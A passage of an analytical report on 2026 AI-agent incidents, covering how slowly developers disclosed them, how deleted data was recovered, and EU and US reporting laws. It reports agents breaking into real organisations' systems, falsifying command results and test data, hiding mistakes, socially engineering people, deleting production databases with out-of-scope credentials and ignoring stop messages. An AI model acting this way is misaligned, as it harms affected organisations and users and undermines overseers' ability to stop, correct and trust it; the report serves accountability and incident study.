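METR's collection of 44 incidents includes only those that somebody caught, which also weakens one of its more reassuring findings. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Wijk and colleagues later found transcripts of the Hugging Face attack in which agents had falsified the results of commands.

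These registers contain little about revocation, attribution or rollback. METR scores each incident on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. Manifold's published results identify the model in some cases, but not the account or the person responsible. The Vienna database includes interference with shutdown controls, which concerns whether a stop worked, but ITWeb gives no stopping times. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, from another security vendor, records how each event came to light and whether it caused real harm. It gives no base rates, so nobody can use it to work out how often agents fail.

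### Four cases and what came before publication

Individual cases give more detail than the registers about what prompted a disclosure:

| Case | First known action (2026) | Made public | Time between | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks | OpenAI's post of 5 August about a similar testing mistake |
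| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | Mid-May | Early September | About 16 weeks | A report by Reuters |
| OpenAI's agent and an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | Late September | About 14 weeks | OpenAI's email to the Australian government on 10 September |

All four disclosures took longer than Manifold's median. The cases are prominent and involve large developers, so they aren't representative. In the Anthropic, Google and Medicare cases, the agents were also taking part in tests, and the developer was responsible for the model. The table doesn't include retailers or banks that run agents bought from someone else.

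Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI. Its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, which Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates back to April. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the UK AI Security Institute followed on 4 August, so all three disclosures came within two weeks.

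These disclosures may have come close together because OpenAI's prompted the other companies to look for similar incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites. If a search like that also uncovered the three earlier intrusions, the delay was mainly due to slow detection. It is also possible that Anthropic already knew about them and found it easier to publish once a competitor had done so. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing when Anthropic's staff discovered the intrusions, not just when the company disclosed them.

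Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's post of 5 August, which said that a model had attacked a real website during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside security firm. The name of the test's fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Google disclosed almost the same combination of errors on 18 September, according to *The Tireless Threat* in the newsletter AI Central. Gemini had guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others.

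From 5 August, any developer that ran such tests had a good reason to check them. If Google found its case through such a check, it searched, investigated and published within 44 days. If it had known since May, it did not disclose the case for about four months.

The Security Institute's disclosure covered more of the response. During its test, an agent had created fake accounts and sent messages to real people to get them or their coding assistants to run malicious code. According to Mondaq's summary, the institute told GitHub before publishing, and GitHub suspended the agent's account. They then worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users. The institute also admitted that it could not yet establish when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Mondaq's summary gives no times or recovery rates.

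### The breach that OpenAI decided not to announce

OpenAI's handling of edits to a German-language coding wiki is the clearest case of a company choosing not to publish information it had. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made since mid-May. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and had kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared.

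Both accounts of the motive fit the explanation from incentives, since in both OpenAI had a record of the incident and someone who knew about it. By OpenAI's account, it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards. Researchers learn little from a second example of a known behaviour, but the people who run the wiki have to deal with the edits either way. OpenAI also sent an incident report to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when (Fortune, 2026), so it is unclear whether the regulator heard from OpenAI before the press did.

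On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework and six more incidents. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company called its earlier disclosures ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* make it possible to calculate the delay without the time spent on detection:

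| Incident | Discovered | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it could not find | 25 May | 114 |
| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | 25 May | 114 |
| Many copies of a model wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes | 9 July | 69 |
| A model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work | 9 August | 38 |

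OpenAI had wanted to collect several cases before publishing. It now plans to report them individually and sooner, even if it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. But the framework gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, so OpenAI could follow it and still leave out a second incident like the wiki one. A customer also couldn't use the reports to estimate how often agents fail, because repeated failures are the least likely to appear.

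A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a different scheme, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Keeping records matters when a company discovers an incident months later, because the log may otherwise be gone by then.

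### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

The Australian case has the most complete public timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. An internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

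| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI had documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Until the agency's security staff began to assess the email | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Until the prime minister's office and national security officials knew | From 10 September | 9 days |

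The first two periods add up to 83 days. Counting from 18 June gives 84, but that count combines the American date for the breach with the Australian date for the email. If the documents are right, AI Central is wrong to say that OpenAI waited three months after detecting the activity, because most of that time passed before detection.

Slow detection therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier runs. The records existed, but nobody had searched them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

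OpenAI attributed the other 29 days, which detection can't explain, to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. He also said that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That would explain why the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

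Kwon's account suggests that responsibility was divided and that engineers handled a matter senior people should have taken over. But Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying reporting by Guardian Australia, states that OpenAI's legal team worked on the email alongside its security team, and that they used AI to generate parts of it. On 1 September, nine days before the email, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in person, and the breach did not come up. Either Altman knew about it and OpenAI withheld the information from a senior member of the affected government, or the information had still not reached him about three weeks after his security team wrote it down.

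Concealment alone doesn't explain OpenAI's conduct well either, because the company reported a breach that it might have been able to keep secret. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By September, OpenAI was less certain that it could keep the breach secret than it would have been in June, because outside researchers were now looking for traces of its agents. Later in September, Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, published evidence that OpenAI's agents had tried to extract data from another Australian health agency.

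OpenAI's own later conduct is the strongest evidence that the 29 days were avoidable. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This was one case, handled while Australian politicians were watching closely, but it shows that OpenAI could give notice within days once it had decided to. Kwon and Anthropic both supported mandatory reporting. Orr told the same hearing that Anthropic had found no such breach of Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Under Dye's model, that statement makes Anthropic's silence more informative, because outsiders no longer have to wonder whether it has searched.

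### When a delay protects someone

Companies can have good reasons to delay disclosure. An early announcement may alert attackers to a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, and is more likely to contain mistakes. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but accepted that the right interval depends on the type of incident and how long it takes to secure the systems. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, suggested following the established practice for software flaws, which he said may mean contacting a product's users before making anything public.

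This is a reason to delay publication but to give private notice early. Only Services Australia could repair its portal, and while OpenAI was validating the facts, anyone else who found the flaw could still use it. Agency staff confirmed the vulnerability four days after seeing the email, and had already begun to strengthen the system. With earlier notice, they might have done the same in August. A company that passes on every suspicion will send some false alarms, but the recipient can check its own server better than an outsider can.

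The delay of about two weeks between the email and the public announcement is easier to defend. Some of that time went into confirming and fixing the flaw. The government also wanted to control the timing, and the released messages show its staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Someone who looked only at the time to publication would blame the company for the whole delay.

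A company can't promptly notify users it can't identify. OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images to public hosting sites. According to AI Central, OpenAI can't identify the people affected because its systems can't connect the images to the accounts they came from. Without that record, greater willingness to disclose would not help those users find out.

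## Deleted data: what was reported about stopping and recovery

A developer whose agent breaks into another organisation's systems may be the first to know, and can choose when to announce it. When an agent deletes its own user's data, the user often finds out within minutes and can post the conversation online, so these cases become public quickly, but mostly from the user's side. The hosting company holds the logs and backups that determine what can be restored.

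### Replit: a rollback the agent called impossible

Replit lets people build apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The agent then deleted the live database during a freeze on all changes that Lemkin had declared. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement that it had "destroyed all production data". This statement is weak evidence of the damage, because the agent had reportedly also produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry.

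The agent also claimed that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, but the engineer Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company passage that credits Replit with the recovery. Both accounts can be true, since the rollback was a feature of Replit's platform.

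Replit had already described that feature in its quick-start guide. According to the passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes. It also discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the context of the conversation with the agent. A user who rolls back before saving the chat could therefore lose part of the record of what went wrong, though Lemkin had posted screenshots.

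Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July, two days after Lemkin's post. SFist (2025) quotes him calling the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he mentioned a one-click restore from backups and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

Masad also announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to a development database and developers move them into the live one by hand. SaaStr concluded that this would have protected Lemkin's data. SaaStr also reported that the agent now has mandatory access to Replit's internal documentation, so it can suggest a rollback. In July, the agent had probably generated its answer about recovery without checking what the platform could do.

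Separating development and live databases prevents some damage, but what a user can recover still depends on the database and the subscription. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, users on all plans can roll back a development database to a checkpoint, but Core customers can restore a live database only to a point in the previous seven days. In the forum thread *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, one user reported that a support request was still unanswered after 24 hours and feared that the restore window would close before a reply came.

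Replit made the agent and hosted the database, so it had the backups and the record of the agent's commands, and Lemkin had the record of the conversation. No other company had to act before he could get his data back.

### PocketOS: three months of bookings

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, used a coding agent from Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It stored its data with the hosting provider Railway.

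In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, using an access token it took from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed live data to be deleted. Railway's API, the interface through which software sends it commands, carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

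Railway kept backups of a customer's volume in that same volume. Its *Backups* page offered daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but more frequent backups would only have put more copies there. Crane could find no usable backup less than three months old.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The agent deletes the volume, and within ten minutes Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
| 25 April | Rental customers arrive to collect cars that PocketOS has no record of; after more than 30 hours, Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
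| 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| 28 April | Railway publishes its account |

The deletion date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* entry. Crane wrote in his post that he had waited more than 30 hours for an answer, which Euronews (2026) describes as the length of the outage. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps in its data. Recovering the complete data took about three days.

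In the meantime, Crane contacted lawyers and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some new customers who no longer had an account in the restored database.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He did not say outright which copy Railway used.

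Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access, which customers cannot narrow. Abdelwahab listed narrower types, including tokens for a single project, but acknowledged that the setup process had not made the choice obvious. Railway's record of the token could show which type it was. Neither side disputes that the token allowed much more than the task required.

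Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident Railway extended this to deletions made through the API. This would have helped Crane, who noticed at once. But if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, a company that doesn't notice the deletion until Monday would be too late to undo it.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the explanation for the agent's actions comes mainly from the "confession" Crane asked it to write. The model generated that text afterwards, in response to an accusation, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The command is much better evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it and Railway confirmed receiving an authenticated request.

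### OpenClaw and the stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw assistant to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new material. Yue said her instruction was lost in the process.

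Willison describes the Meta AI director's screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop, while the agent kept running commands to clear old emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message that it stopped only after she had "killed all the processes on the host".

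A typed order to stop reaches an agent as more text for the model to process. The harness may hold the message until the current run finishes, and even if the model receives it immediately, the model may still generate another command. Ending the process doesn't depend on the model, because the computer stops running the harness. But unless Yue also withdrew the agent's access to her mailbox, the agent could have resumed after a restart.

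Her original instruction had the same weakness, since it existed only in the conversation. An email credential that allowed reading but not deleting would still have applied after compaction. The freeze at Replit and the safety rules at PocketOS shared this weakness if they were only text for the agent to follow. Crane himself called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

Reports disagree about what happened to the emails. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200, while TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of the software company Kore.ai, reports that it deleted or archived more than 200. Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent tried to delete emails. An archived email is still in the account, but a deleted one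 can be recovered only while the email provider keeps it, so the figure of 200 does not show how many emails were permanently lost.

The agent ran on Yue's own computer, so she most likely has the full record. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction, but Yue believes compaction had removed it. The record could resolve this contradiction, since the saved input to the model would show whether the instruction was still there when the deletions began.

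### Kiro: who caused the outage

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses its own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard, carrying a Reuters summary, reported that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report on the cause.

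Amazon published a reply almost immediately. The company blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program acts under), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

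These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A role that is too broad explains why a deletion was possible, and Kiro's decision would explain why one happened. Docker, a software company, argues on its blog that "user error" is a misleading description because giving an agent a human operator's permissions was a design decision. Amazon's own remedies also suggest that the problem went beyond a misconfigured role, because they include mandatory review by a colleague before anyone changes live systems, which correcting a role would not require.

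Three kinds of record could help decide between the accounts:

| Record | Would support Amazon's account | Would support the press account |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the role | An engineer gave Kiro more access than AWS's rules allowed | Kiro had the access AWS normally gave it |
| Log of the Kiro session | An engineer asked for or approved the deletion | Kiro chose the deletion and nobody approved it |
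| Similar changes across AWS | People with the same access cause such deletions as often | Kiro causes them more often |

Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. To test this claim, outsiders would need to know how many changes and how many mistakes people and agents each made.

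The two sides also disagree about a second incident. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which implies that an incident did occur. The statements are compatible if "affected AWS" means "affected AWS's customers".

Amazon made the agent, employed the engineers and ran the infrastructure, so it didn't need another company's records to explain the outage. Divided responsibility between companies therefore can't be why the report went unpublished. Amazon may have thought the outage too small to announce, and it also had a commercial reason not to draw attention to a mistake by a tool it sells.

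### Agent, backup or terms of service

The agents did not help with these recoveries, and Replit's agent nearly discouraged one. An agent can also report a deletion that never happened. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, reported that Railway's built-in agent claimed to have erased a live database. Railway's automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots marked the changes as "Discarded", so the platform had never applied them.

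Recovery required a surviving backup, but having one did not guarantee that the customer could use it. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same API command and deleted the wrong volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway's infrastructure held any backup or snapshot. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups, although Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps them whether or not customers set up their own.

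Railway staff also answered this customer in a duplicate thread, so the customer may have recovered the data later. If not, PocketOS may have fared better because the employee on the forum didn't know about the disaster backups, which would fit the explanation from divided responsibility. Railway may also have tried harder after Crane's post spread widely, as the explanation from incentives would predict. Or the backups may have covered PocketOS's volume but not this customer's. Railway could help narrow down these explanations by publishing how many customers asked it to reverse an API deletion before 24 April, and how many of them got their data back.

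Backups made recovery possible for both Lemkin and Crane. Replit's terms let Lemkin start a rollback himself, as a feature of the product. Railway's published terms gave Crane no comparable right and described the deletion as permanent. He got his data back because Railway had a copy and was willing to restore it. Crane listed published recovery commitments among the changes he wanted.

Railway has since given customers more control through point-in-time recovery, which lets them restore a database's contents from a chosen moment if they switched the feature on beforehand. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announces that people and agents can also do this from the command line. The restored data goes into a separate service and the existing database stays unchanged, so a mistaken restore need not destroy newer records.

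### Restored data and lasting consequences

Keeping the existing database matters because a business carries on working while it waits for recovery. By the time Railway recovered PocketOS's original data, Crane's customers had spent the weekend re-entering bookings and presumably taking new ones. The recovered copy would have contained the three missing months but not that weekend's work, so somebody would have had to merge it with the existing database, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

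Even a perfect merge would not have helped the rental offices on Saturday morning, when drivers were at the counter and staff could not look up their reservations. Recovering the data on Monday corrected the records, but it could not recover the hours spent on emergency work or undo anything drivers did after being turned away. Those effects can only be compensated for. Replit compensated Lemkin by refunding what he had paid for the tool, though that amount may not have matched the time he lost.

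Each company has only part of the information needed for a full account. Railway could report that it recovered 100% of PocketOS's data in about three days. PocketOS could count the bookings it rebuilt by hand and the customers without an account whom Stripe billed. Only the rental businesses know how many drivers left without a car, and they had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic under which they could ask for that loss to be counted.

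## Legal duties, investigations and contracts

A law could give the rental businesses in the PocketOS case a right to ask for a count of their losses. It would also test whether system design explains why companies don't disclose such records. If companies produce a record soon after a law requires it, technology was not holding them back. In the Medicare case, released emails and a parliamentary inquiry have already revealed a timeline that OpenAI had not published.

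Statutes have so far done little to test what organisations disclose. Europe's most detailed duties start in December 2027, and the American states that require incident reports plan to publish only aggregated information about those reports.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, or as safety components of regulated products. Classification depends on a system's purpose, so autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, but one that issues refunds probably would not, even if it moves money without human oversight. The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in the technology codes for the bodies that will assess systems before sale, but this creates no separate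 duties for agents.

Five articles matter most for the four functions. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider":

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Who gets the record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | No recipient specified |
| 14 | People can override or reverse its output and stop it | No record required |
| 19 | The developer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The developer |
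| 26 | The deployer does the same, and suspends a system that may present a risk | The deployer keeps the logs; the developer or distributor and the national authority learn of the risk |
| 73 | The developer reports serious incidents | The national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |

The EU AI Act's logging duty is broad but vague. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no format or specific fields for these purposes. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 12 does require logs to record when each use began and ended and who verified the result.

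A recruitment agent's log might therefore meet Article 12 without a field for whoever approved a rejection. Nian and colleagues showed that no amount of other data can make up for such a gap. Help Net Security warns that a regulator may ask a company, six months later, to prove that nobody has altered the log. An ordinary application log may not provide that proof.

The six-month retention period is much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs by default in 2025. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the duty covers only logs under a company's own control, and data protection law can shorten the period. Neither article requires the developer and the deployer to use a shared transaction number or combine their logs, so both could comply in full and still be unable to match their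 records.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Arguably, an agent with a valid credential and a queued payment has not reached a safe state, but the article does not mention credentials or set a time limit. People must also be able to reverse the system's output. A manager can reopen a rejected application, but Article 14 does not explain what reversal would mean for a message that someone has already read.

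Under the EU AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a rule for when that person intervenes, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company that kept such a record could calculate how long its interventions took, although the Act doesn't require it to.

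### Incident reports and the people who read them

Developers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident immediately after they establish a likely link between it and their system. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a maximum of 15 days, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits run from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an agent could act unnoticed for two months without anyone missing a deadline.

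Once a company knows about an incident, it may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so it could not justify weeks of silence by saying it was still validating the facts. If the 15-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before its email. The developer must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Responders to agent incidents often rebuild machines and replace software in a hurry, which can destroy evidence.

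The Act also deals with divided responsibility more directly than most of the voluntary schemes. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. When one company built both the model and the system, incident reports generally go directly to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the developer's home country.

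None of these five articles requires a company to publish a log, a stopping time or an incident report. A job applicant must be told that a high-risk system is helping to decide her application, but she does not receive the log. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company under its supervision has broken the rules or when it accepts binding commitments. Each decision names the company and gives the main findings and any penalty. Outsiders may therefore learn about a company's poor log after an enforcement case, but there is no comparable official record of good logs.

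The Office can also fine companies that give it false or incomplete information. If a company refuses an information request that the Office has formally ordered, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers make it expensive to claim falsely that a figure doesn't exist. They would help separate withheld records from missing ones, provided that the Office asks for figures on revocation or recovery.

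### The postponed dates

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the main duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

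Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside these rules until it makes such a change. Developers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt depends largely on whether a new model or set of tools counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

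It is less clear when the duty to report incidents under Article 73 takes effect. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. That September it published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which describes an early warning system for authorities and clearer accountability for developers. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

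Under a separate duty in Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. This may be why OpenAI sent the Commission its report on the edits to the German wiki. Even when a regulator has such a report, the people affected may have to learn about the incident from the press.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. A retailer that runs a refund agent on someone else's model has no duties under these laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely tracking the other two, with one major addition:

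| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The state | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million |

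The Illinois reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the developer has 24 hours to report if someone's life or physical safety is at imminent risk. Commentators disagree about when the reporting duty takes effect. A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a reseller of government technology, gives 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin a year later.

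The short deadlines apply to very few incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model weights or loss of control if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The deletion of PocketOS's database would not qualify. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack does, since agents falsified some command results but nobody is reported to have been hurt.

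These laws barely cover revocation, audit trails, attribution or rollback. Developers must publish a framework covering such topics as risk thresholds, protection of model weights and incident response. A framework might describe who can shut down an agent, but the topics Davis Wright Tremaine lists don't include how quickly a revoked credential stops working, what share of actions can be traced, or how many mistakes were reversed.

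The Illinois law comes closest to addressing the work of deployers in its rules on internal use. According to Cooley, large developers must send the emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Such an assessment would cover OpenAI's research agents. Cooley mentions no duty to publish the summary.

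Illinois's audits could provide better evidence, because an outsider will compare a company's conduct with its promises. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must describe each way the developer has failed to comply and recommend improvements. The developer must keep the auditor's report for the life of the model plus five years. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

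The two law firms differ on what becomes public. Skadden says the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and must also send them to the state. Crowell & Moring mentions only a high-level summary being published, with the state receiving the report on request. The difference is large for outsiders, because a company could state in a summary that it "substantially complied" without describing a single failure.

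An auditor can check a 30-minute limit for shutting down an agent if the developer's framework sets one, but has no number to test if the framework promises only a "timely response". A cautious developer might therefore make fewer specific promises once audits begin.

### What officials have published so far

California's law has been in force longest of the state laws, but its first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, and the law exempts individual incident reports from public records requests. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) reports that Illinois will publish a similar summary from 2028. That summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

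Pooling protects companies that report, which may make them more candid, but it also removes most of the information a customer needs. If the state announced that four developers had reported nine incidents, nobody could tell whether one company accounted for six of them, or whether developers that reported nothing had no incidents or failed to notice them.

Carahsoft's fact sheet gives maximum penalties in Illinois of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest size that requires an audit, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Someone harmed by an agent can't use the law to demand its log.

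Federal politicians disagree about how much should become public. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged the government and companies to share more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for the harm their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

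### Who accessed Amazon's website?

Before a court can hold someone liable for an agent's action, it has to decide whose action it was. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity led to the first federal appeals court ruling on agents that use websites on someone's behalf. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders.

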